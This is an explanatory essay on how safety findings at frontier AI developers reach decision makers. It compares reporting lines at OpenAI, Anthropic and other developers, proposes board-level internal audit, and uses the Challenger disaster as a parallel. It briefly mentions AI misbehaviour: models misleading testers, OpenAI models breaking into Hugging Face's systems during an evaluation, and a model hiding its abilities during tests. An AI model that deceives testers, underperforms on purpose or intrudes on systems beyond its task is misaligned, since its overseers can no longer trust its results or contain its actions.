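# Checking AI developers' internal safety reports through channels independent of management

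## How a safety finding travels to the people who decide

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour. For example, they test whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether it misleads its testers. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, employ safety teams for this work. The teams write up their results in safety reports, which range from half-page test summaries to long arguments about how much risk a model poses.

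A safety report normally goes up the management line, from the team's own manager through more senior managers to the chief executive and the board of directors. The decision makers at or near the top of this line, who can approve, delay or stop a launch or training run, are senior executives, the board or a board committee. An adverse finding, unlike a clean result, gives managers along the way a reason to interfere, because it is evidence against a planned launch, training run or internal use, and those managers are often responsible for the schedule too. An independent channel is a route for safety information that nobody in the management line can close, edit or punish people for using. It can be an audit team that reports to the board, an outside evaluator, or an employee's protected line to a regulator.

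### From the test log to the boardroom

Suppose that, eleven days before a launch, a tester has a new model try forty times to break into a practice network, and it succeeds six times. Company policy requires extra safeguards at five successes. Two of the six exploited a flaw in the practice network, so the true count may be four. The tester starts a repeat, which will take two weeks, and writes a report that lists all six successes, notes that two are doubtful, and states the threshold. Pressure can affect the result even at this stage. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who build a model often run its evaluations too, and that their incentive to release quickly may lead them to play down a worrying result, "consciously or not".

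Her team lead has to summarise nine assessments like hers on one page. He writes "limited success on network attacks, retest under way", which is true but omits the count and the threshold. The executive who runs the launch reads his page alongside others from the legal, security and product staff. An engineer has offered her a filter that blocks requests of this kind, so she marks the item "mitigation in place", although nobody has yet tested the model with the filter on. The chief executive hears that the safety team raised something about cyber attacks and that the launch team has dealt with it. The retest finishes three days after the launch, with seven successes, and somebody files it for the next model.

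A safety finding may reach the board only as a green mark on a slide, or not at all. Non-executive directors work part-time, as Schuett notes, and depend on what the executives tell them. The executives may tell them what they think the directors want to hear.

A safety finding can be weakened on its way to decision-makers without anyone lying. Test results are noisy, and a competent manager questions them. She also knows about fixes that the tester hasn't heard of, and her own readers have only ten minutes. But with a launch date to meet, she settles every doubtful point in favor of launching, and she asks for more proof from people who want to delay than from people who want to proceed. A reviewer who looks only for false statements won't find the problem, because it shows only when successive versions of the report are compared.

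### Challenger: 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000

Something similar happened at NASA, the American space agency, in 1986. On January 28, the space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. A presidential commission later questioned people at every level of the chain.

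The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compared the odds of failure that different people gave.

| What might fail | Who made the estimate | Chance per flight |
|---|---|---|
| The whole shuttle | Working engineers | about 1 in 100 |
| The whole shuttle | Management | 1 in 100,000 |
| The main engines | An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
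| The main engines | Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| The main engines | Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| The main engines | NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman remarked that, at management's odds, NASA could fly a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. The engine figures are more useful for studying a reporting line, because Marshall's engineers reported to the managers in the last row. The managers' estimate of the risk was more than 300 times lower than the engineers'. The manufacturer's own engineers gave an estimate closer to management's than to that of Marshall's engineers, so the disagreement was not simply between engineers who saw the risk and managers who didn't. Feynman gathered his material partly from informal interviews and did not say how many people he asked, so the table shows only a range of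 opinions.

The engineers were too optimistic as well. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper account of a later NASA study, which put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, including Challenger's last. If those figures are right, management would have received an estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten even if the engineers' number had reached them unchanged, though it would still have been a thousand times closer than the one they used.

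Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to protect their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean that they and their engineers had almost stopped communicating. NASA's practices give some support to the second explanation. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, the agency preferred to seek reliability through design and left quantitative risk analysis aside, so a number that nobody had calculated could remain in use for years. NASA officials said they relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probability. Feynman replied that this didn't explain the gap, because management's figure contradicted the engineers' judgment.

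He also traced how a safety rule can weaken even while everyone follows it. The original rule for the engines let a part fly for a given time only if two samples had each run for twice that time without failure. American aviation practice counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. The earliest cracks in the shuttle's blades appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit at that same time, which removed the twofold margin. It was then argued that only a complete fracture counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. The O-rings had a similar history. Their design allowed for no erosion, but when hot gas on an earlier flight eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which rings were known to fail, officials called this a safety factor of three.

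Feynman (1987) recalled a NASA briefing on the space shuttle's booster seals that ended with a page of recommendations. In one bullet point, NASA called the lack of a good secondary seal "most critical", but further down the page it said flying could safely continue, so a busy reader could come away with either conclusion.

The evening before the launch, with a freezing night forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest they had flown. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, traces what happened to that recommendation. Marshall's managers disputed it by telephone, and one said it appalled him. Thiokol's people left the call for half an hour. During the break, a senior vice president asked Robert Lund,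 the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund later testified that his job had always been to show that the motor was ready, but he had ended up trying to prove that it would fail. He could not prove that, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

The same manager, Stanley Reinartz, had already decided not to take the matter to the next level. Marshall's director had heard at about seven that evening that people at Thiokol were worried about the seals in the cold. At about five the next morning he asked about it and learned that the two sides had resolved it. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, and Jesse Moore, the senior official above him, told the commission they had not known of the objection before the launch.

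Written reports had been leaving out bad news for much longer. In *The Silent Safety Program*, another chapter of its report, the Presidential Commission found that a 1983 rule change had ended the requirement to report flight safety problems and trends to Aldrich's level. None of Marshall's monthly problem lists for 1984 and 1985 went to managers at that level. Most of the problem reports carried a code implying that the joint had a backup seal, although NASA had classified it since 1982 as having none. Crews had found O-ring erosion on the flight just before Challenger's, but nobody had entered it in the tracking system by launch day. The commission concluded that Moore had been misled unintentionally.

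### Right, delivered, used

A safety report can be wrong, it can be right but fail to reach the decision makers in full and on time, or it can reach them and change nothing. These failures need different remedies, and the Challenger disaster involved all three to some degree.

To find out whether a report is correct, a checker has to repeat the tests behind it or go through the raw results, because even a clean record of who sent what to whom won't show this. Thiokol's engineers were right about the danger, but their evidence was thin. When Marshall's people asked Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for delay, to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so, and someone on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75 degrees.

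Investigators can check whether a report reached the decision makers by comparing drafts, dates and distribution lists. By this test, NASA clearly failed at the top before the Challenger launch. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision makers would have launched had they known all the facts, and the launch director testified that he would not have. Both statements came after seven people had died, so they are weak evidence of what the decision makers would have done that morning. There is much stronger evidence that they did not know all the facts.

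Thiokol's managers, on the other hand, had heard their engineers out in person, so a better channel would not have changed their decision. The Presidential Commission concluded that they reversed the recommendation at Marshall's urging and to accommodate a major customer. To judge whether a decision took account of a finding, a checker needs the reasons the decision makers gave at the time, and those reasons have to address the finding itself. Going ahead despite a finding does not prove fault. Boisjoly told the commission that he would never deny managers the right to hear an engineer and then decide for themselves.

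An independent channel mainly helps safety findings reach the people who decide. It may also improve how findings are written and how people respond to them, since people write more carefully when an outsider will read the draft and find it harder to dismiss a document that the board also has. Claims that a channel does more than this should be supported with evidence.

### Who controls the checker

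Many bodies call themselves independent. Five facts help test that claim: who appoints the checker, who pays it, who can dismiss it, who controls the information, and who controls publication.

The managers whose work is under review usually also appoint and dismiss the reviewers. The Presidential Commission found that safety offices at two NASA centers worked under the organizations they were supposed to check. At Marshall, the head of reliability answered to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle's hardware. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) described a similar arrangement in OpenAI's published rules at the time. The chief executive appointed the group that reviewed dangerous test results, and the board relied on that group for the information it needed to counterbalance the chief executive. Caputo contrasted this with the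 US Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms and can be removed by a president only for cause. A company can in effect dismiss an outside evaluator by not renewing its contract, which requires no explanation and leaves no trace.

Underfunding weakens a safety office more slowly, without anyone abolishing it. NASA's Chief Engineer had overall responsibility for safety and a staff of twenty, but one of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. The Federal Reserve is funded by interest on the securities it holds, so a legislature can't weaken it by withholding money. Caputo proposes that AI companies set aside a fund for their safety reviewers that doesn't depend on the company's growth.

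Control of information probably matters most, because even a checker with a secure job will repeat the managers' view in good faith if they see only what the managers select. Before the Challenger commission's first public hearing, Feynman went to engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and the second line of his notes from that day records scorched O-rings. Two days later, NASA officials briefed the commission and told it a small fraction of what he had already heard. NASA's acting head, a former student of his, had recruited him, which should have made him a poor choice if independence depended on who made the appointment. But he had a professorship to go back to, and he knew whom to ask.

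How much publication matters depends on who is meant to read the findings. A team that reports only to the board can be independent without publishing anything, provided no manager can withhold or rewrite its reports before the board sees them. An evaluator meant to inform the public is not independent if the company can veto its report or delay it until after the launch.

### The case for a single line

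There are good reasons to send every finding through one chain. It is fast, because one person at each level can weigh a finding and act on it. It also limits how many people see a working method of attack or the details of an unreleased product. Extra checkers take time and money, as Caputo concedes, and a board that receives uncoordinated reports from several of them can develop what Schuett calls "assurance fatigue".

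The strongest argument against bypassing managers is that they are responsible for the program, and the Challenger case supports it. Aldrich, who was in charge of the shuttle program, complained to the commission that NASA headquarters and Marshall had held a series of reviews of the booster joint in the summer of 1985 without going through his office. The money for new test hardware had bypassed him too. He said that if it had gone through him, he would have seen that something was going on. As a result, he knew less about the joint than people above and below him.

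The drawback is that one person can stop a warning. By his own account, Reinartz stopped one on his own judgment. Marshall's director knew part of the story and spoke to both Moore and Aldrich before the launch, but he didn't mention it because he was outside the reporting channel to them and understood that the matter was closed.

After the Challenger accident, NASA kept its existing reporting line to top management and added a second by appointing a head of safety who reported directly to the agency's Administrator. It also set up a separate system through which staff and contractors could take a concern to an independent agent if they did not get a proper response through the normal route, and it said this system did not replace that route. Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) that any employee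 could halt an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the board found safety staff who frequently accepted critical risks without numbers or arguments to justify doing so.

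## Mapping who reports to whom at each developer

A checker should start with the documented reporting lines, because they show who was supposed to receive a finding and therefore whom to ask about it. Lines that look sound on paper do not guarantee safety, since NASA's looked sound after the Challenger accident and the agency still lost Columbia. Frontier developers describe their reporting lines in several documents, which they revise often and separately.

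### Drawing the map

The main document is the safety framework, which sets out how a developer tests models for serious dangers and who decides what to do about the results. Its version and effective date matter because the rules can change within months. Five versions of Anthropic's framework took effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the April 29 version gave a separate trust the right to approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports. Someone checking a decision from March therefore won't find that approval, and its absence isn't a breach.

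The next documents to collect are the charter of the board's safety committee or the announcement that set it up, the current list of directors, and the system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe their tests. A system card may show who reviewed the results and when, which helps establish whether anyone followed the rules in the framework. The list of directors should also be compared with the list of executives, since the same person may be both a checker and one of the people being checked.

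The next step is to identify who writes the safety report, who recommends what to do, who makes the decision, who can overrule it, and who reads the report on the board's behalf. Each role should have a name and a date beside it. If the company gives only a title, or just "leadership", the map should record that as a gap, because nobody can find out whom an unnamed group answers to.

The map needs separate arrows for authority and information, because a board may have the authority to stop a launch but depend for its facts on the executive who wants to launch. It should also show whether someone must send the board a document or the board can only request it. Before the Challenger launch, Jesse Moore at NASA could have requested any document, but he didn't know that anyone had objected.

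The five tests of independence (who appoints, pays and can dismiss the checker, and who controls the information and its publication) apply mainly to the people who recommend or overrule decisions. A committee that can reverse a chief executive's launch decision is supposed to be independent of management, although the chief executive is not, so the map should show whether the chief executive picks the committee's members or writes its briefing papers.

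The last step is to grade the evidence for each arrow. An arrow is "published" if the company has put the rule in a public document, though people may not follow it. It is "claimed" if the company says that something happened but outsiders can't see the record, and "unknown" if neither applies.

### OpenAI: from the test to the chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before launch, and for each test it decides in advance what score would suggest a dangerous level of ability. The results go into a Capabilities Report. If the model needs protections, a Safeguards Report describes them, how well they work, and how much risk remains.

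The framework doesn't specify which team writes these reports. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied doing so. Whichever account is right, a checker needs the names of the people who wrote the report it is checking and of the managers who set their deadlines.

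Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can ask for deeper testing, recommend launching, or recommend other conditions. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

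In the earlier practice network example, the Capabilities Report should include both the count of six and the limit of five. The advisory group could still discount the two doubtful successes, since the framework lets it weigh all the evidence instead of following the score. But OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, along with its decision and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. A later reader could therefore find out at what stage the count was reduced from six to four, and who argued for the change.

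The group does badly on the tests of appointment and dismissal. The company's leadership appoints its members and its chair for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. A member who recommends against a launch late in her term therefore depends on the leadership she opposed for reappointment. Caputo criticized a similar arrangement in OpenAI's rules in 2024, and the current text keeps it. The chair also makes any final decision for the group, and the framework does not provide for sending a minority view upward.

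An OpenAI spokesperson defended the short terms as a way to balance experience with fresh perspectives, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article in Obsolete. The article named Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, as chair. Since the post rotates, a checker should ask who held it on the day of the decision.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

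At OpenAI, a committee of the board sits above the chief executive. When the company set it up in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, so he helped oversee his own decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies the robustness of AI models, joined the board and the committee later. In September 2024, OpenAI turned the committee into what it called an independent oversight committee, with Kolter as chair, and Altman left, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

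OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) set out the committee's remit. Company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and it receives regular reports on technical assessments and post-release monitoring. Together with the full board, it oversees launches and can delay one until the company has addressed safety concerns. It is unclear from the announcement whether the committee could delay a launch without the rest of the board, and a checker would want to find out. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and require reports, but the board holds the power to reverse decisions. Formal power may also be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

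OpenAI has since changed its corporate structure. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC. The committee's oversight covers both organizations. Bret Taylor chairs both boards.

In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He will also attend the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their makers intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in the same field. He knows how safety evaluations can mislead, so he can ask for the raw results and understand them, which is useful on a committee that relies on briefings.

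His independence is harder to judge. Management didn't hire him for this job, and the Foundation's announcement describes him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. It omits what the Foundation pays him and whether he holds any OpenAI equity. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. According to a footnote, he will recuse himself in that role from all OpenAI matters and from model evaluations generally. The recusal addresses one conflict of interest, but it also makes him unlikely to bring the government's test results to the committee.

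According to the public documents, most of the committee's information comes from OpenAI's leadership, either as briefings or as reports the committee requires. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI also promised "regular engagement with representatives from OpenAI's safety and security teams". This could be a second source, independent of management, depending on who chooses the representatives, whether an executive sits in, and whether Kolter can call a tester without telling the tester's manager. The announcement doesn't specify any of these.

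In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI wrote that it would complete its own review and then discuss it with the committee and the advisory group. This order had a good technical reason, since engineers had to reconstruct what the models had done, but it also meant that OpenAI would draft the account of its own conduct before its overseers discussed it. OpenAI may also have briefed the two groups earlier.

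None of these documents requires anyone to give the committee a paper that management hasn't prepared or selected. The committee could largely fix this with its existing powers by requiring the original Capabilities Report, the test logs and the advisory group's written reasoning for every major launch, and comparing them with the briefing. An internal audit team reporting to the committee could do that comparison routinely.

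GPT-6 Astra is the most serious case the structure has had to handle. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1, 2026, that the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards for a model at this level during development as well as before launch. In the framework, OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that by mid-August the company was rewriting it because Astra might already have reached "Critical". A checker therefore has to establish which version of the framework governed the decision to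 launch.

OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical describes what the model can do and is not evidence that the committee approved the launch. Anyone told that the committee cleared Astra should ask for the meeting date and the papers members were given, and whether they voted or only listened. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, says that determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and "overseen" by the committee, so some could reach neither. It also says that OpenAI was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It would be useful to know whether the executives or the committee stopped that launch, and on whose report.

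OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee serious risks for EU purposes. Material changes to the framework go to these directors and to the Safety and Security Committee, but the framework has no equivalent rule for assessments of individual models. A checker in Europe should therefore ask what the Irish directors saw before a launch, and whether any of them also work for the managers they oversee.

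### Anthropic: the officer, the board and the Trust

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective July 8, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and this feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment go ahead.

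The board usually becomes involved after the chief executive and the officer have approved a report. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management. Including the feedback is a good rule because, if a tester wrote that the evidence for a safeguard was weak and the chief executive disagreed, the directors should be able to read both views.

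The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves in one situation, when the decision to go ahead depends heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add little to dangers that other developers' models create anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February version, described the rule as applying when a decision rests partly on such an argument. Under the July text, the rule applies only when the argument plays "a major role". The policy doesn't specify who judges that, so the two executives may decide for themselves whether they need anyone's approval.

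There is also a timing gap, because Anthropic doesn't issue a risk report with every new model. Suppose it publishes one on March 1 and launches a much more capable model on March 20. It must then publish an analysis of the new model's risks, but the rule about notifying the board covers risk reports, and the next one might not come until September. The Trust gets regular briefings that include test results, and the directors may well hear of the launch in other ways, but the policy sets no deadline for telling them. If Anthropic deploys a riskier model internally between reports, it must examine in the next report whether that decision still looks reasonable. This review helps with later decisions but comes too late to prevent the deployment.

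The Responsible Scaling Officer would make a poor independent check because the officer is one of the decision makers. The officer approves launches, interprets the policy, oversees whether the company follows it and receives reports of violations, although staff can also take those reports to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. The policy doesn't specify who designates the officer or who can dismiss them. Somebody has to run the process, so none of this is improper, but a checker shouldn't treat the officer's approval as an independent review of the chief executive's.

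The Trust does better on the five tests. It was originally designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic and to choose a majority of the company's directors within four years. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees. A chief executive has reason to take the Trust seriously because of its power over board seats, so the map should show how many current directors it has chosen.

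The Trust still depends largely on Anthropic for information, but since April 29, 2026, it has been able to request an external review of a risk report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewer. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board receiving it and has thirty days to comment, so the review may arrive after the decision. Anthropic has written that it may later require the review to come before the decision.

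At least 200 employees also receive the final, unredacted risk report. They can't hear what the chief executive tells the directors in a meeting, but a tester among them can check whether the report includes her adverse finding. An omission would stay hidden only if many people missed it or kept quiet about it.

The public knows less about whether Anthropic follows these rules. When it revised the policy in October 2024, it disclosed several lapses under the old one, including a round of evaluations completed three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The incomplete tests matter more, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, but outsiders had no independent evidence of this. The current policy provides for a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether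 the company followed its procedures, so the reviewer could find full compliance even if a risk estimate was wrong.

OpenAI's board has clearer formal power to stop a launch, while Anthropic's board receives better documents. If I had to choose one for a board, I would choose the better documents, but a director who learns of a danger after the launch has missed the easiest chance to act on it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

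Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta builds its models in-house, so the reporting lines for both end at the board of a very large listed company that has many other things to oversee. One advantage for a checker is that listed companies file a yearly proxy statement naming their directors and board committees. The checker can then read the committees' charters to see whether any of them is responsible for AI risk.

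The frameworks these companies published in 2025 gave less detail about the people involved. In February, Google DeepMind gave internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, the job of approving the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. Such a council is part of the management line unless someone outside management appoints its members. Meta's framework from the same month left the decision to a leadership team without naming its members. In August, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, described "risk owners," each responsible for reducing a particular risk, which is a different job from deciding whether to launch.

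A checker should replace these texts with the versions in force on the date of the decision. The checker should also ask all three companies who signed the last launch decision, which safety report that person had read, and whether any director saw the report before the launch.

### The five maps compared

The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI refer to their 2025 frameworks. "Unknown" marks a question to put to the company.

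| Developer | Who writes the assessment | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the board sees, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unknown which team | Safety Advisory Group (published) | Chief executive or a designee (published) | The board (published); the committee acting alone (unknown) | Briefings from leadership on major releases (published); a review of the o1 model in 2024 (claimed); the papers and dates for Astra (unknown) |
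| Anthropic | Internal experts (published) | No separate body; staff comment on the draft (published) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (published) | Board and Trust must both approve if marginal risk plays a major role (published); other cases (unknown) | Report and staff feedback, promptly after approval (published); launches between reports (unknown) |
| Google DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown | Internal councils approve the response (published) | Unknown | Unknown |
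| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | An unnamed leadership team (published) | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; risk owners handle individual risks (published) | Unknown | Unknown |

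## Setting up an internal audit team that answers to the board

Directors rarely have the time or technical skill to compare their briefing with the original test results. Most listed companies employ an internal audit team for this kind of work, although it has traditionally concentrated on finances. The team checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks.

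People outside corporate governance often use "internal audit" more loosely, to mean any check a company runs on itself. A product team testing its own model would count, but that doesn't give the board an independent source of information. Anyone told that "internal audit" approved a safety report should therefore ask who appoints the head of that team and who reads its findings first.

### The Three Lines Model

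Companies usually decide where to put internal auditors using the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association. As Schuett describes it, the first line is the people who make and deliver the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists, for example in compliance or security, who help the first line manage those risks and challenge it when it manages them badly. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in running the business and reports to the board, typically to its audit committee. Outside auditors and regulators are more independent still and work alongside all three lines.

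The chief risk officer, in the second line, tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of audit, in the third, tells it how far to trust that estimate. In the earlier practice network example, the risk officer should report the number of successes and the limit. The auditor should report that the one-page summary left out both, and that an executive marked the problem as mitigated before anyone had tested the filter.

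Most listed companies have an internal audit team that answers to the board, and the arrangement is especially common among banks and insurers, but that doesn't show it works. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be because well-run companies are more willing to pay for good auditors. Fraud is also easier to define than a dangerous ability in an AI model, so the findings may not carry over to AI developers.

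### Which line the safety team is on

A safety team that tests other people's models and advises on the results is on the second line. When the same team builds the filter that blocks dangerous requests, it is on the first line for that filter, because it is responsible for making the filter work. Many safety researchers do both jobs, but neither puts them on the third line as long as they report to executives.

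A board that has heard only from the safety team has heard only from management, even if the team is honest and worried. Auditors should therefore check the safety team's work too. Its members may resent this because they see themselves as the ones who keep the company in check, but the people who designed a weak test aren't the best people to notice its faults.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' published frameworks and couldn't tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was on the first line or the second. The officer seems to be on both, since approving launches is first-line work and overseeing compliance is second-line work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is more clearly on the second line because it only makes recommendations.

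### Schuett's case for auditors at AI developers

Schuett argues that auditors would find bad safety practices that otherwise go unnoticed. A company may never test for some dangerous ability, so auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and ask the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which tests other developers run. Laboratory results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in the real world. Auditors could try to predict later results from early ones, which would show decision makers how far they can rely on the tests. A model may also one day hide its abilities during a test, and auditors with enough technical skill could check for this themselves.

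Internal auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Pausing development is expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are good enough, and may complete the required steps without asking whether the safeguards work. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents.

The other main benefit is a better-informed board. Schuett cites OpenAI in November 2023, when directors who dismissed Sam Altman reportedly felt he had withheld information from them. He doesn't claim auditors would have prevented the crisis. Informing the board seems easier than improving testing, because comparing a briefing with a test log requires access and patience more than rare talent. Schuett adds that auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers, though he concedes this isn't their usual job.

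Schuett also concedes that auditors cause friction, because they take up researchers' time and can delay a launch. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that added weeks or months. He replies that a delay can also benefit the company, and notes that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The Bard case shows how much a rushed product can cost a company, but not that an auditor would have caught the mistakes.

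Senior managers can also capture the auditors by gaining informal influence over them, even if the auditors are formally independent. Schuett proposes adding outside checkers to counter this. The last limit is skill, since few people know both auditing and frontier AI, and when he wrote, nobody had worked out a method for auditing frontier models. He suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. But the specialists would often come from the teams they have to audit, which makes capture more likely.

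Schuett judges that the benefits outweigh these limits. He had no AI developer with such a team to study, so he argues from experience in other industries and from reasoning about incentives.

### What to audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) addresses the practical choices that Schuett left open. Like Schuett's work, it compares options by argument and example, since no developer had tried them.

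Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions. In a model audit, they check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can do, and whether its filters hold up against determined users. This type of audit examines the danger most directly, but it costs the most and delays launches the most. It also goes out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around filters, and it doesn't test whether someone could steal the model.

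A system audit covers access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of this work, and the results stay valid for longer. The audit can establish whether the company would notice a user getting past the filters, but not how often users succeed.

Governance audits check whether the right people make decisions with the right information. They are the cheapest audits and rely mostly on interviews and documents, so they can miss bad practices that the paperwork hides. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies but left known software flaws unpatched. Attackers exploited those flaws in 2017.

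They consider combining all three the most resilient option and the most expensive. A company that mainly wants to know whether adverse findings reach its board should start with governance. Even then, the auditors need some raw test results, because board minutes alone won't show what an earlier summary left out.

### Who does the auditing

Gomez and colleagues rate the risks of three staffing arrangements. The ratings are their own judgments, not measurements.

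| Staffing | Risk to independence | Risk of missing expertise | Risk to secret information | Risk of high cost or rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company employees only | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Employees with outside specialists | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| An outside firm | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

Auditors employed by the company learn how it works, can follow up on promised fixes, and don't need to take confidential information outside it. Outsiders may still suspect that the audits aren't independent. An auditor who comes from the safety team may end up checking controls she helped design, so the company should bar her from auditing them for a period.

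An outside audit firm can start quickly and brings methods that a young company lacks. But it may want to sell consulting work to the same client, and it needs access to material that a frontier developer has good reason to guard. A company can change its arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, began with outside auditors in 2018, later combined them with its own staff, and by 2024 did most of the work in-house.

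Gomez and colleagues favor a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. This arrangement looks right for a frontier developer, but its low rating for risk to independence holds only if the company governs it properly. If the chief executive can dismiss the head of audit, even independent specialists work for someone with a reason to please the chief executive. The board should therefore appoint and pay the head of audit, and only the board should be able to dismiss them.

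### How often, and how fast

Auditors in most industries examine high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer at that pace would release about three between annual audits. Quarterly audits would keep up better, but they are rare even in dangerous industries because each can take the auditors and the people they question weeks of work. Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the riskiest areas or for the period after a serious incident.

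An unscheduled review takes six to eight weeks and gives the board less certainty than a full audit. Software can also check some controls continuously, but it costs a lot to set up and somebody then has to audit it. Gomez and colleagues recommend combining annual audits for decision-making, more frequent audits for the areas that change fastest, and automatic checks on systems.

None of the slower options would have helped the tester, who had eleven days left before launch. Even a six-week review that began on the day of her test would have ended a month after the model's release. An automatic check might have helped if it had sent the auditors every result above a preset limit when her team lead received it. An audit earlier in the year might also have found that summaries tended to omit the numbers. Internal audit is better at fixing how results are reported before the next launch than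 at stopping the current one, so a board that needs a last-minute check has to arrange it separately.

### What the auditors may see

Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds. Structural information includes organization charts and board minutes. Procedural information covers written procedures and system designs. Operational information comes from interviews, incident records and watching people work. Technical information includes raw test results, logs and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

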